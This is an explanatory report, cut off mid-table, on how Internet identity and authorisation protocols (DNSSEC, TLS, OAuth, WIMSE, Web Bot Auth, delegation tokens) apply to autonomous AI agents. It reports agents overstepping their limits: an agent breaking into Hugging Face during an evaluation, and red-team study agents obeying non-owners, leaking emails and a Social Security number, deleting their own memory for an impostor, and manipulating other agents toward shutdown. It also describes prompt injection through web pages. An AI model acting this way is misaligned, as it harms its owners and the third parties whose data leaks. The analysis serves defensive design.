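# Internet trust architecture for autonomous AI agents

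## What Internet protocols verify today

A handful of Internet protocols let computers that have never dealt with each other check that a name leads to the right address, that a server controls the domain it answers for, that a person has logged in, and that a program has permission to use somebody's account. Engineers developed these checks over several decades, mostly for people using browsers and for programs that do one fixed job. AI agents fit neither description well. An agent is software that chooses its own steps, repeatedly consulting a language model and calling tools or online services until it finishes a task. It can hold valid credentials (data that prove who a party is or what it may do) and still do something its owner never asked for.

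Suppose a small firm tells its agent to keep the office stocked with printer paper and to spend up to $500 a month on it. The agent buys from a supplier that takes orders through its website and through an API, an interface for programs. The firm is the *principal*, the party whose authority the agent uses. It is also the *operator*, because it runs the agent. If it hired an agent from a service company, that company would be the operator. The supplier's site is the *receiving system*, which gets a request and has to decide whether to carry it out. How much can the supplier know by the time the first order arrives?

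### The name and the connection

The agent's computer looks up the numerical address for the supplier's domain name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the Internet's distributed directory. Ordinary DNS answers carry no signature, so anyone able to tamper with them on the way can send the client to a different machine. DNSSEC, a set of extensions to DNS, guards against this. The domain's owner signs its records, and the resolver (the program that looks names up) checks the signatures against keys that lead back to the root of the directory. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the Internet's technical standards, published a DNSSEC specification (IETF, 2005) in which the signatures also cover error answers, so a resolver can tell a genuine "no such name" from a forged one. Hoffman, in *DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC)*, calls DNSSEC the best current practice for authenticating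 where DNS data comes from.

A valid signature proves that the record is the one the domain's owner published, but nothing about the owner. A swindler who registers a misspelling of the supplier's name can also publish records with valid signatures.

Next, the agent's computer connects to the site using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses, which encrypts the connection. The server presents a certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority that ties a domain name to a public key. The authority issues the certificate after the applicant shows control of the domain, for instance by placing a file the authority specifies on the site. During the handshake, the server then proves that it holds the matching private key. This confirms that the server represents that domain and that nobody in between can read or alter the traffic. TLS does not verify that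 the business behind the domain ships paper to people who pay for it, and the swindler can get a certificate for the misspelt domain too.

Ordinary TLS authenticates only the server, so the supplier still knows almost nothing about the client beyond its IP address.

### What the supplier can find out about its customer

With mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft by engineers from OpenAI, Okta, Amazon Web Services and other companies, describes mutual TLS as the most common way for agents to authenticate at the connection level. It also describes how this breaks at large sites, where load balancers, proxies or gateways in front of the servers often end the TLS session and open a new one behind them. The program that handles the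 paper order then sees a connection from the supplier's own load balancer rather than from the client. Signing each message separately avoids this problem but requires protection against someone replaying a signed message later.

Even when nothing interrupts the connection, mutual TLS proves only possession of a key, so anyone who has copied the key can pass the check. If the firm has one certificate for the whole office server, the supplier cannot tell the purchasing agent from the accounting software on the same server.

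Many services recognise programs by an API key, a fixed string that the program sends with each request. Kasselman and colleagues advise against using API keys for agents because the keys usually stay valid for a long time, are not cryptographically tied to the sender, and convey no identity.

Device attestation appears to go further than any of this. A security chip or a protected area of the processor signs a measurement of the software on the machine, and a verifier compares the measurement with the values it expects. Kasselman and colleagues include this in what they call posture assessment, which can also cover the software's origin, its configuration, where it is running, and plain assertions by the operator. The result can determine whether an agent gets a credential, what attributes the credential contains and how long it lasts. Their draft leaves the choice of method to each deployment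 and prescribes no format for the evidence.

Attestation establishes the state of hardware and software at the time of measurement. For a conventional program, that comes fairly close to establishing what the program will do. It does not for an agent, because the same unaltered program takes different actions depending on the text the model receives. An agent that orders paper one day and a printer the next would produce the same measurement on both days. The model may also run on another company's servers, outside the measured machine.

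To verify a person, a site has her log in with a password or a passkey (a key that her phone or computer stores). It then gives her browser a session cookie, a string that the browser sends back with every later request. The login proves that somebody with the password or passkey was present at the start, but after that the site checks only the cookie. The firm could give its office manager's password to the agent, and plenty of software has worked that way. To the supplier, the agent's orders would then appear to come from the office manager.

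### OAuth and the access token

OAuth exists largely because of that habit. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists what goes wrong when people share passwords with programs. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets everything the account can do, for as long as the password lasts. The owner can shut out one program only by changing the password, which shuts out all of them, and a break-in at any one of them exposes the whole account. OAuth gives the program a separate credential with narrower powers, and it distinguishes four roles:

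- The **resource owner** can grant access to something protected. Here that is the firm, in the person of the office manager who has the account with the supplier.
- The **client** is the application that makes requests with the owner's authorisation: the agent.
- The **authorisation server** authenticates the owner, obtains her approval and issues tokens. The supplier runs it.
- The **resource server** holds whatever the client wants to reach: the supplier's ordering API.

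Usually, the agent sends the office manager's browser to the authorisation server with a list of what it wants to do. She logs in and approves the request there, so the agent never handles her password. The server sends her browser back to the agent with a single-use code, which Hardt recommends should expire within ten minutes. The agent authenticates itself to the server and exchanges the code for an access token. It attaches that token to every order, and the ordering API checks the token before serving the request.

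An access token is a string that stands for a particular grant, with limits on what the client may do and for how long. The limit on what the client may do is called the *scope*. OAuth's basic notation writes it as a list of words separated by spaces, in any order, each of which adds a range of access. The authorisation server decides which words exist and what they mean, and it may grant less than the client requested. The supplier might offer `catalogue:read` and `orders:create`. Another supplier might name the same operations differently or give the same words other meanings.

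Kasselman and colleagues fit agents into this scheme with few changes. In their draft, the agent is the OAuth client, and its token contains identifiers for both the agent and the user it acts for. The supplier can therefore tell whether an order came from the agent or the office manager, which it couldn't do if the agent had used a borrowed password.

The supplier can conclude from a valid token that somebody in control of the firm's account approved this client for these kinds of operation, and that the approval has not expired. This is much more than it could learn from an IP address. But the `orders:create` scope does not include the product or monthly sum in the firm's instruction.

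### Where an agent makes its choices

Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as a *workload*, meaning a running piece of software, that goes back and forth between a language model and a set of tools, services and resources until it reaches a stopping condition. Either the model or the agent's own program logic determines when that is. They set the loop out in six steps, which for the paper order would run like this:

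1. The firm gives the agent its instruction. (This step is optional, since some agents start on their own.)
2. The agent sends the model the context it has: the instruction, descriptions of the available tools, the results of earlier calls.
3. The model returns output from which the agent selects a tool or service to call.
4. The agent calls it, say by sending an order to the supplier.
5. The supplier's response comes back, and the agent may add it to the context. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the task is done.
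6. The agent may report to the firm.

The supplier takes part in steps 4 and 5. The choice of what to order is made in steps 2 and 3, in an exchange between the agent's program and the model that the supplier never sees. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model any access to the agent's credentials, so that nobody can use prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in text that the model reads) to extract them. This sensible precaution also means that authentication identifies the program that sent the order but gives the supplier very little information about the model output that led to it. Step 5 then adds the supplier's response to the context, perhaps a price list with a special offer at the top, so the next choice depends partly on text that the ordering firm did not write.

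Some engineers dislike the definition. WIMSE, the IETF working group on the identity of running software, discussed the draft by Kasselman and colleagues in July 2026. According to the minutes, one participant asked to keep "agent" and "workload" separate, another opposed the work at that stage because it conflated definitions, and a third doubted that a program with only a client name and a secret counts as a workload. More speakers supported the work than opposed it, and by September the group had adopted the draft as the basis for its own document. The recorded objections concern what to call an agent, and so how to give it an identity. Nobody in the minutes disputes the loop, which is the part of the definition that matters for the supplier's problem.

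### Why the older checks were good enough

None of these checks ever examined conduct. They served as a stand-in for trust because of what usually stood behind the credential.

The customer placing an online order was often a person who had logged in, was looking at the screen, and would probably notice if the basket held forty cartons instead of four. If the order looked odd, the supplier could phone her. Other orders came from software with fixed behaviour, such as a stock-control script that orders one item whenever the count drops below a set number. Once the supplier knows which script is calling, it knows roughly what the script will request.

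*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) is an individual draft whose sole author works at a security company. Sharif argues that every mechanism in current use assumes that a human made the decision, supervised it, or at least authorised a narrow class of actions in advance, and that none of these assumptions holds for autonomous agents. He writes that "OAuth authenticates the container", but not whatever runs inside it and makes the decisions.

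Sharif overstates the case in places. Hardt's specification lets a client specify a scope each time it asks for authorisation, whereas Sharif has clients declaring their scopes once, at registration. Kasselman and colleagues describe a way for a client to publish its details at a web address, where a server can look them up without the prior arrangement that Sharif assumes is necessary. He is also wrong that nobody authorised a narrow class of actions in advance, because the firm authorised its agent to buy up to $500 of paper a month. But that limit exists only in a sentence addressed to the agent, where the supplier cannot check it.

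A client's identity was never a fully reliable guide to what it would do. Employees misuse their logins, thieves steal keys, and Hardt already had to provide for disabling a client that an attacker had taken over. Still, Sharif seems right on the most important point. Knowing which client is calling now does little to predict the call, because a model selects the agent's actions while the program is running.

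### Three unanswered questions

After OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, the Internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis built a broader argument on this gap in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment* (July 2026). In his view, the Internet worked as designed during the incident, letting independent systems work together without prior arrangement. Public documentation, open interfaces and shared protocols make the network easy for people to build on and just as easy for an agent to navigate. He therefore rejects the conclusion that agents need a more closed or fragmented Internet, and argues that the missing piece is a way to judge authority. Existing protocols can establish "who is connecting", but they will increasingly have to establish "what is acting" as well.

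He writes that systems on the Internet today cannot easily determine whether an agent is acting within the authority its principal delegated to it, whether the agent's objectives still match its operator's intentions, or how to interpret an action that is technically authorised but operationally unexpected.

Suppose a firm authorizes its agent to spend up to $500 a month on printer paper. If the agent orders $900 worth in one month, it has exceeded its authority, even though its token is valid and the scope covers placing orders. If it buys exactly $500 worth every month while the cartons pile up, it has stayed within its authority but done something the firm did not want. The supplier has a different problem if thirty small orders arrive in one night, because they might come from a fault, a stolen token, or an agent that has found that small orders ship free.

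Komaitis's opinion piece proposes no mechanism, so its argument depends on his account of what current protocols do, which the specifications largely support. His question about authority already has a partial answer, since a resource server can refuse any request outside the token's scope. The remaining gap is between that scope and what the principal meant to allow. His question about intentions is harder, but less new than it sounds. Logins never revealed what an employee intended, and suppliers could accept that because they could question and, if necessary, sue a person who misused an account.

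In a later essay, *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) put less weight on the agent's objectives. They argue that the risks come mainly from people giving capable systems consequential permissions, and much less from machines developing their own intentions. They therefore ask more concrete questions: which agent is acting, on whose behalf, who authorised it, what exactly it may do, for how long and under what conditions, and whether anyone can verify, constrain, audit and revoke those permissions.

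An OAuth token of the kind Kasselman and colleagues describe meets more of that list than talk of an Internet unprepared for agents might suggest. It can identify the agent and the user, and it has an expiry time. It is weakest on what the agent may do and under what conditions, because the supplier has only two words separated by a space, and neither includes the firm's $500 limit.

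## Identifying an agent

An OAuth token can name the agent that placed an order, but it is less obvious what that name refers to. A firm may have bought its agent from a software company that sells the same program to hundreds of other customers. The program calls a language model that is replaced every few months, and three copies of the program may be running on the firm's server, each working on several jobs. People use "the agent" to mean the program, the model, one running copy, or the process handling one job.

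### What the identifier could refer to

An agent's identifier could refer to at least five things: the operator, the software product, the model version, the running instance or the single task. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems identifiers that outsiders can look up, with each identifier attached to an instance, such as one chat session. The paper compares this to aircraft, where an identifier picks out one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other 747s. Someone dealing with an AI system could use its identifier to check its safety certifications or find out whom to contact when it malfunctions.

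Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the identity of a trained model, a configured agent (its instructions, tools and credentials), a running workload, and a delegated authority. They warn that conflating these leads people to solve the wrong problem, and a few awkward cases suggest they are right.

If the firm moves its agent to a cheaper model overnight, the agent's behavior can change considerably even though the firm, the product, the process on the server and its key all stay the same. A model-version identifier would reveal the switch, but only if the operator reported it truthfully. Developers publish model cards, which describe how they trained and tested a model, but as Otsuka and colleagues point out, nothing cryptographic connects a card to the model that is running.

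Or suppose the firm makes a thousand copies of the agent to clear a backlog. If the copies share a key, the supplier sees one customer and can't tell which copy ordered forty cartons. If each copy has its own key, the supplier sees a thousand customers, and its limit of ten orders a day per agent now allows ten thousand. An operator that gives every new process a fresh key can tell its own copies apart, which is how Otsuka and colleagues describe workload identity. They also say that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without binding it to hardware, and this is true when somebody copies a program together with its key.

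The system prompt is the standing text that the operator puts in front of every task, and one new sentence in it about bulk discounts could turn an order of four cartons a month into forty. The operator could publish a hash of the prompt (a short fingerprint computed from the text) so that the supplier would notice any edit. But correcting a spelling mistake would also change the hash, and the hash would stay the same if hostile text on a web page overrode the prompt while the agent was working.

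Two firms might run the same agent product. If one doesn't pay its bills, the supplier needs to know which firm operates each agent so that it doesn't blame the other. If the product has a fault that sends every order twice, the supplier needs to know which customers use that product, which it can't tell from the operators' names.

No single identifier covers all of these cases. Each supports some inferences and leaves other things free to change:

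| Identifier | What a receiving system can infer | What can change while the identifier stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whom to bill, contact, block or sue | Product, model, instructions, number of copies |
| Software product and version | Which known faults to look out for | Operator, instructions, often the model |
| Model version | Roughly what abilities and weaknesses to expect, if the operator's statement is true | Instructions, tools, the text the model reads |
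| Running instance | Which process sent a request, and which one to cut off | Model, instructions and task, during the life of the process |
| Single task | Which requests belong to the same job | The plan for the job, and the text the model reads along the way |

A task identifier also has no history, because each task gets a new one. A customer's past orders can inform the supplier only if the supplier also has one of the longer-lasting identifiers.

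### Agents as workloads

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues settles on the running software. They call their model the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS, and the working group's replacement for the draft keeps that abbreviation in its file name. Because they define an agent as a workload, it can get its identity in much the same way as any other program in a data centre. For the firm's purchasing agent, the steps are roughly these:

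1. The firm assigns the agent exactly one identifier. This is a URI, a string in the general format of a web address, and it must be unique within the firm's *trust domain*, meaning the systems that share its security policies. It might be `spiffe://firm.example/purchasing`. The prefix stands for SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, a widely deployed scheme that fits the more general identifier format of the WIMSE group.
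2. When the agent starts, a provisioning service carries out the posture assessment, checking the evidence about the software and its surroundings against the firm's policy.
3. If the agent passes, the service issues a credential that binds the identifier to a public key and has an explicit expiry time. The credential can be a certificate for use in TLS or a signed token that travels with messages.
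4. The agent's program proves to the receiving system that it holds the matching private key. The language model never has access to that key.
5. Before the credential expires, the service assesses the agent again and issues a new one. In SPIFFE, each credential comes with its own short-lived key.

Because the credentials are short-lived, a stolen key soon stops being useful. The firm can also shut out an agent by declining to renew its credential, without notifying every service the agent has used.

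For connections that pass through proxies, WIMSE has two ways of signing individual messages. A *workload proof token* is a signed statement the agent creates for one message. It names the intended recipient and contains an expiry time and a unique number, which help the recipient detect a replayed copy. The agent can instead sign parts of the HTTP request directly, including the method, the path and a digest of the body. If someone between the firm and the supplier changed four cartons to forty, the digest would no longer match the body.

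This works most smoothly inside one organisation, where the same people run the agent, the provisioning service and the systems that check the credentials. The paper supplier is outside the firm, so it has to find the firm's public keys and decide whether to trust the firm's provisioning service. The WIMSE architecture had left out of scope how to find the keys of an unfamiliar trust domain, but the minutes of the July 2026 IETF meeting record a separate proposal for doing this.

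### When agents share an identity

According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

An outside service can't always tell which of a customer's agents took an action. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes one way this happens. Agent platforms may host many agents for each customer, perhaps one for every chat channel or code repository. The employee who creates an agent usually has no authority to set up credentials at the outside services it will use, so nobody sets them up and all the customer's agents share one credential.

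Carleton proposes moving the work to the platform. An administrator configures the outside service once to accept statements that the platform signs on the customer's behalf. The platform then signs a short-lived statement for each agent, containing a permanent identifier that it never gives to another agent. The agent exchanges this statement for an access token. The service accepts an agent it has never seen before if the right platform signed its statement, and sets the agent's permissions based on properties the platform asserts, such as its group or role. To retire an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it.

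The service could then trace a bad order to one agent, but it would have to trust the platform to identify that agent correctly. Carleton works at Anthropic but presents the draft as exploratory, not as the company's position. The draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf, and its security section is still a list of things to write.

An instance identifier is also of little use to a supplier that doesn't know whose instance it is. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) proposes a credential containing identifiers and public keys for both the agent and its owner. In one example, an agent tries to join a campus network. If the network can identify only the agent, it may treat it as a guest. If the credential also shows that the agent belongs to Alice in research and development, the network can give it access suited to her department.

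The owner might sign the agent's request before it reaches the identity server, act as a gateway for all such requests, or answer a challenge from the server. Each arrangement has weak points. A compromised agent might persuade its owner to approve something harmful, and an attacker who took over a gateway could forge approvals for every agent behind it. Ni and Liu, who work at Huawei, also allow an automated policy engine to act in the owner's place, so the owner's signature doesn't necessarily mean that a person reviewed the request.

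### Signed web requests

Most websites have no prior arrangement with the agents that visit them. Sites have usually recognised automated visitors by IP address or by the User-Agent string, a line of text that a client sends to identify itself. Anyone can copy the string, and a cloud company may rent the same IP address to different customers from one month to the next.

In May 2025 Meunier (2025) told the IETF's HTTP group about two drafts for replacing these clues with signatures. The work is now called Web Bot Auth and has its own working group. In the group's current draft, Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a process that goes as follows:

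1. The agent's provider creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory, normally at a fixed path on its own domain.
2. The agent adds a header to its request that gives the location of the directory. It signs this header together with the name of the site it is visiting, the times at which the signature starts and expires, and a fingerprint of the key.
3. The site fetches the directory over TLS, finds the key with that fingerprint and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the directory for later requests.
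4. The site records the directory's address as the visitor's identifier, and decides for itself whether to serve, slow down or block that visitor.

Because the identifier is an address, not a key, the provider can replace its keys and the site will still recognize it. But the site must remember which address each key came from. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a key at his own address, make one ordinary visit so that the site stores the key, and then sign a request with that key while giving a well-known company's address. A site that looked up only the key would find it, accept the signature and attribute the request to the company. It would never fetch the company's directory, so the company could not prevent this by changing anything there.

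By default, the signature covers the site a message is sent to, but not the page, the method or the content of an order. Anyone who captures a signed request can therefore send different requests to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. An agent may also sign the path and a digest of the body, and an agent that places orders should. Meunier and Major don't require this because most automated traffic only fetches pages. WIMSE's profile for HTTP signatures does require the digest, and its editor confirmed that the two efforts were not aligned, according to the minutes from July.

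A provider cannot revoke a key quickly. It can delete a stolen key from its directory, but sites keep accepting the key until they refresh their copies of the directory.

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A provider can abandon an address with a bad reputation and start again at another. They designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, and a missing signature is not evidence of dishonesty.

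The signer is often a platform. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents" as agents that end users direct, but whose requests are signed by the infrastructure or remote browsing service they run on. If the paper-buying firm used such a service, the supplier would get a valid signature from the browsing company, but thousands of other customers' agents might send requests under the same identifier. WorkOS, a login software vendor, reports that Cloudflare is experimenting with an extra header to name the operator when someone else signs. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let providers publish a description of an agent, including its purpose and how many requests to expect. Providers would write these descriptions themselves, so their reliability would depend on the provider.

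### Names anchored in DNS

Web Bot Auth already relies on domain names. A site trusts the directory because TLS shows that it came from the right domain. Other proposals would make the domain name the basis of a fuller public record for each agent.

The best-known system for identifying agents is the Agent Name Service (ANS), now a Linux Foundation project. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, describes it as doing for agents what DNS does for websites. In his account, each agent's operator and software version are registered. Before dealing with an agent, a business can check who operates it, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether its ownership or software has changed. Sine is chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the standard, so his company stands to gain if every agent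 needs a name.

In Sine's own example, a company uses a procurement agent to compare suppliers. One of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name the same, and nudges it towards recommending the supplier's products. Comparing software versions wouldn't reveal the sale because the software is unchanged, and DNS and TLS wouldn't reveal it because the domain still works and its certificate is valid. Detecting the sale therefore depends on the ownership record, which the new owner has a strong incentive not to update. Sine doesn't explain how ANS would detect the sale. A check outside the protocol, such as a search of company registers, might reveal it, but trust would then depend on whoever did the checking.

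A rival scheme, DNSid, comes from Innovation Labs, a division of the domain-registry company Identity Digital. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DNSid would use cryptographic proof to tie an agent's lasting identity to an existing domain name, and that Cerf, who co-designed the Internet's basic TCP/IP protocol, has joined the group's advisory council. Identity Digital has largely the same commercial interest as GoDaddy.

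Names are still useful. To tell an airline's booking system from an imitation, a shopping agent needs roughly what DNS and certificates already give a browser. People can also attach reviews, complaints and invoices to a name that stays the same for years. These uses depend on control of the name, which the technology can prove, but claims about an agent's conduct or loyalties need other evidence.

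### From the same key to the same behaviour

Site operators who recognise a key tend to expect the same behaviour as last time. They assume that because the private key is secret, the signer is the same one as before. They also assume that the signer is still running the same software, which will behave in much the same way.

A stock-control script that signs with the same key is probably still the same software, because its owner rarely rewrites it. An agent's key still identifies the signer about as reliably, barring theft or sharing, but it is much weaker evidence that the software is unchanged, because an operator may replace the model or edit the system prompt every week without changing the key.

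Otsuka and colleagues emphasize randomness, since the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Randomness alone is the smaller problem, because a supplier can tolerate an agent that makes a mistake in one order out of a thousand, as long as that rate stays constant. Changes to the model, the prompt or the surrounding text can change the rate, and an attacker can change it deliberately with a hostile web page. When the rate can change, a thousand orders without incident are much weaker evidence about the next one.

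Changes to the model, the prompt or the surrounding text can alter how often an agent's orders go wrong, and an attacker can alter that rate deliberately with a hostile web page. A thousand uneventful orders are therefore much weaker evidence about the next one than they would be if the rate were fixed.

Agents with different keys may not behave independently. A thousand agents, each with its own key, may all run the same product on the same model. If a badly worded price list leads one of them to order forty cartons by mistake, it may well mislead many of the others on the same day. A supplier that treated them as independent customers would underestimate this risk.

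A familiar key still gives the supplier some confidence because of the operator's incentives. An operator that wants to keep buying paper has a reason to keep its agent under control, and a lasting identifier lets the supplier withdraw credit or service if it doesn't. This works only if the operator would lose something by starting again under a new name, which it wouldn't at sites that give strangers the same terms as established customers.

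### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It found that most do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. According to the index's *Further Details* page, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Some browser agents had features designed to get past systems that block bots.

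Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the developers. They did not test how the agents behaved, so they could have missed an agent that signed requests if its developer didn't mention it. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

This has probably changed since then. Financial IT's *Fingerprint Launches Signed AI Agent Ecosystem* (2026), a vendor announcement from February, lists OpenAI, AWS AgentCore, Browserbase, Manus and Anchor Browser as sources of signed agents. Fingerprint promises that customers can detect authorised agent traffic "with 100% certainty", but a signature can't support that claim, since Meunier and Major expressly exclude authorisation from what it proves. Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent* reports that Google added a User-Agent string for its browsing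 agents in March 2026 and is also adopting cryptographic identification. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* reports that Visa and Mastercard have also implemented signatures for agent traffic.

DataDome's *AI agent identity crisis* reports that 80% of agents rely on User-Agent strings instead of stronger methods. DataDome sells bot detection and benefits from the impression that agents are hard to identify. Its figure is compatible with the much lower rate of signing in the Index because DataDome counts published IP ranges and reverse DNS lookups among the stronger methods. It describes all the stronger methods as cryptographic proof, which is wrong for a list of IP addresses.

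These figures count products and companies, not agent traffic. The share of traffic that carries a signature could be very different from the share of products that sign, because one large browsing platform can sign for thousands of agents, while an agent running on someone's laptop may never sign anything.

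## Acting on someone's behalf

A supplier that can identify an agent must also find out whose authority it is using. The firm's purchasing agent has no account of its own, so it orders paper through the office manager's account. With *delegation*, the agent uses her authority and the supplier can see that it is a separate party, whereas with *impersonation* it uses her credentials and the supplier sees only her.

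### One name or two

Many authorisation servers issue access tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed lists of named fields. Either of these two would let the agent place an order:

| Field | Meaning | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Server that issued the token | `login.supplier.example` | `login.supplier.example` |
| `sub` | User whose authority it conveys | `office-manager` | `office-manager` |
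| `act` | Party acting for that user | absent | `purchasing-agent` |
| `aud` | Service that should accept it | `orders.supplier.example` | `orders.supplier.example` |
| `scope` | Permitted operations | `orders:create` | `orders:create` |
| `exp` | Expiry time | 14:00 | 14:00 |

Only the `act` (short for "actor") field differs. Some servers record the agent under `client_id` or `azp` ("authorised party") instead. Those fields usually identify a registered application, so they may not show which copy is calling.

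With the impersonation token, the supplier's log shows the agent's order for forty cartons as the office manager's own, and she can't easily show otherwise. The supplier also can't set a lower limit for the agent than for her, or block the agent without blocking her. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, therefore recommends replacing impersonation with delegation.

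When credentials don't identify the agent, a service can also misjudge what its user is able to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor's agent that logs into a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and opens every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the portal had identified the user as a text-only agent, it could have requested that a person review the video.

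Agents still impersonate people largely because it works without anyone's cooperation. A website built for people often has no way to issue a separate token to a program, but it will accept clicks from any logged-in browser. According to South's white paper, OpenAI's Operator works this way, and such agents bypass every control a service has placed on its API. Web Bot Auth's signed requests can show that a browsing platform sent the click, but not what the user allowed.

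A shared API key has a similar effect, because the service cannot tell apart the agents and scripts that hold it. An agent's identity can also be lost before its request reaches the final service. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools. The agent calls an MCP server, and that server calls the final service. South points out that MCP does not fully standardise how the server should authenticate for this second call, so developers often devise their own method. Even if the agent presented a valid delegation token to the MCP server, the final service may never see it.

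### The confused deputy

Even when the token contains both names, the agent may be carrying out someone else's wishes. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, describes an older form of this problem. Its story, which Hardy calls "nearly true," comes from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare had installed a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and stored them in a file in SYSX, so it had permission to write to files in that directory, according to EPFL's summary of the story. The directory also contained the system's billing records, in a file called BILL. One user gave BILL as the file for his debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite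 the billing records.

The user had no right to access that file. But the compiler had two sources of authority, according to the UT Austin lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, and it used its own permission for a request that should have depended on the user's. The operating system checked the compiler's permission correctly, but it should have checked the user's.

The incident convinced Hardy that computers needed *capabilities*, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler one for the output file. He had none for BILL, so he could not have made the compiler write to it.

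An agent that reads web pages can make the same mistake. Suppose the purchasing agent is comparing prices and opens a page containing a hidden instruction for automated buyers to order forty cartons of premium paper. If the agent follows it, the agent uses the firm's authority to carry out an instruction from whoever wrote the page. The supplier still receives a valid token with the right user, the right agent and a sufficient scope.

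In one respect this is harder to fix than Hardy's case. The compiler's programmers knew that the file name came from the user, so they could have made the compiler check the user's permission. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) observes that a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. The program around the model can record where each passage came from, but it can't reliably tell which passage led the model to give an order.

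Capabilities could still provide a partial remedy. The agent could compare prices with a token that only permits reading catalogues, and get a token for ordering once it has finished reading strangers' pages. South and colleagues argue more generally that a tricked model can do no more harm than its permissions allow. This doesn't work when the agent has to read a supplier's page in order to buy from that supplier, because it then holds the ordering token while reading text it can't trust.

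### Agents that obeyed strangers

People can also send agents instructions directly. Shapira and colleagues studied what happens when those people are not the agent's owner. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on its own virtual machine and had email and access to a Discord chat server, where its owner, other researchers and sometimes other agents could write to it. The agents could run commands and edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

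The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that didn't look openly harmful. Two of them listed directories, created files and transferred data for a researcher who had no authority over them. Another researcher complained about lost emails, claimed to be short of time, and asked an agent called Ash for a table of all recent messages. Ash returned 124 records, mostly unrelated to him, and later the text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email, but forwarded the whole email with the number in it.

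Ash also mistook an impostor for its owner. A researcher changed a Discord display name to match the owner's. In the channel where the two had been talking, Ash checked the account's permanent user ID, saw that it hadn't changed, and refused. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, Ash accepted the name, deleted the files containing its memory and configuration, and handed over administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, though this works only on platforms that have such an ID.

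The case closest to Hardy's involved a shared document. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The document was on a website where the researcher could keep editing it, and he later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. He also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked. Throughout, Ash used powers that its owner had given it to follow a text that a non-owner could rewrite at any time.

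Many attacks failed. One agent refused instructions hidden in encoded text, in an image and in more than fourteen variations of fake administrator tags. Another refused to alter stored emails, though it was technically able to. When a researcher emailed two agents claiming to be their real owner and to have been locked out by an impostor, both rejected the claim. But they checked it by asking the Discord account that the email said the impostor controlled, so they would have been wrong if the claim had been true.

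Shapira and colleagues show that such failures occur, but they did not try to estimate how often or record every failed attempt. Several researchers tried to pose as an owner before one succeeded. They also gave the agents few restrictions and ran them on software that was still buggy. A firm with a tightly restricted agent should expect fewer failures, though the study can't be used to estimate how many fewer.

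Better tokens would not have revealed most of this to a receiving system. Ash acted through its owner's server and its own real email account. A token with the owner under `sub` and Ash under `act` would have been accurate every time, because the owner had given Ash that authority. The token records that grant but not who prompted a particular request.

### Three hops to the supplier

Agents can also hand parts of a job to other agents. Suppose that at 10:00 the purchasing agent passes its job to a sourcing agent at another company, which starts a short-lived checkout agent to place the order. The firm's authority now travels three hops before the supplier sees it:

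| Grant | What the recipient may do | Spending ceiling | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm to purchasing agent | Search catalogues and order any paper from any supplier | $500 | 10:50 |
| Purchasing agent to sourcing agent | Order A4 paper from any supplier | $200 | 10:30 |
| Sourcing agent to checkout agent | Order A4 paper from this supplier | $120 | 10:10 |

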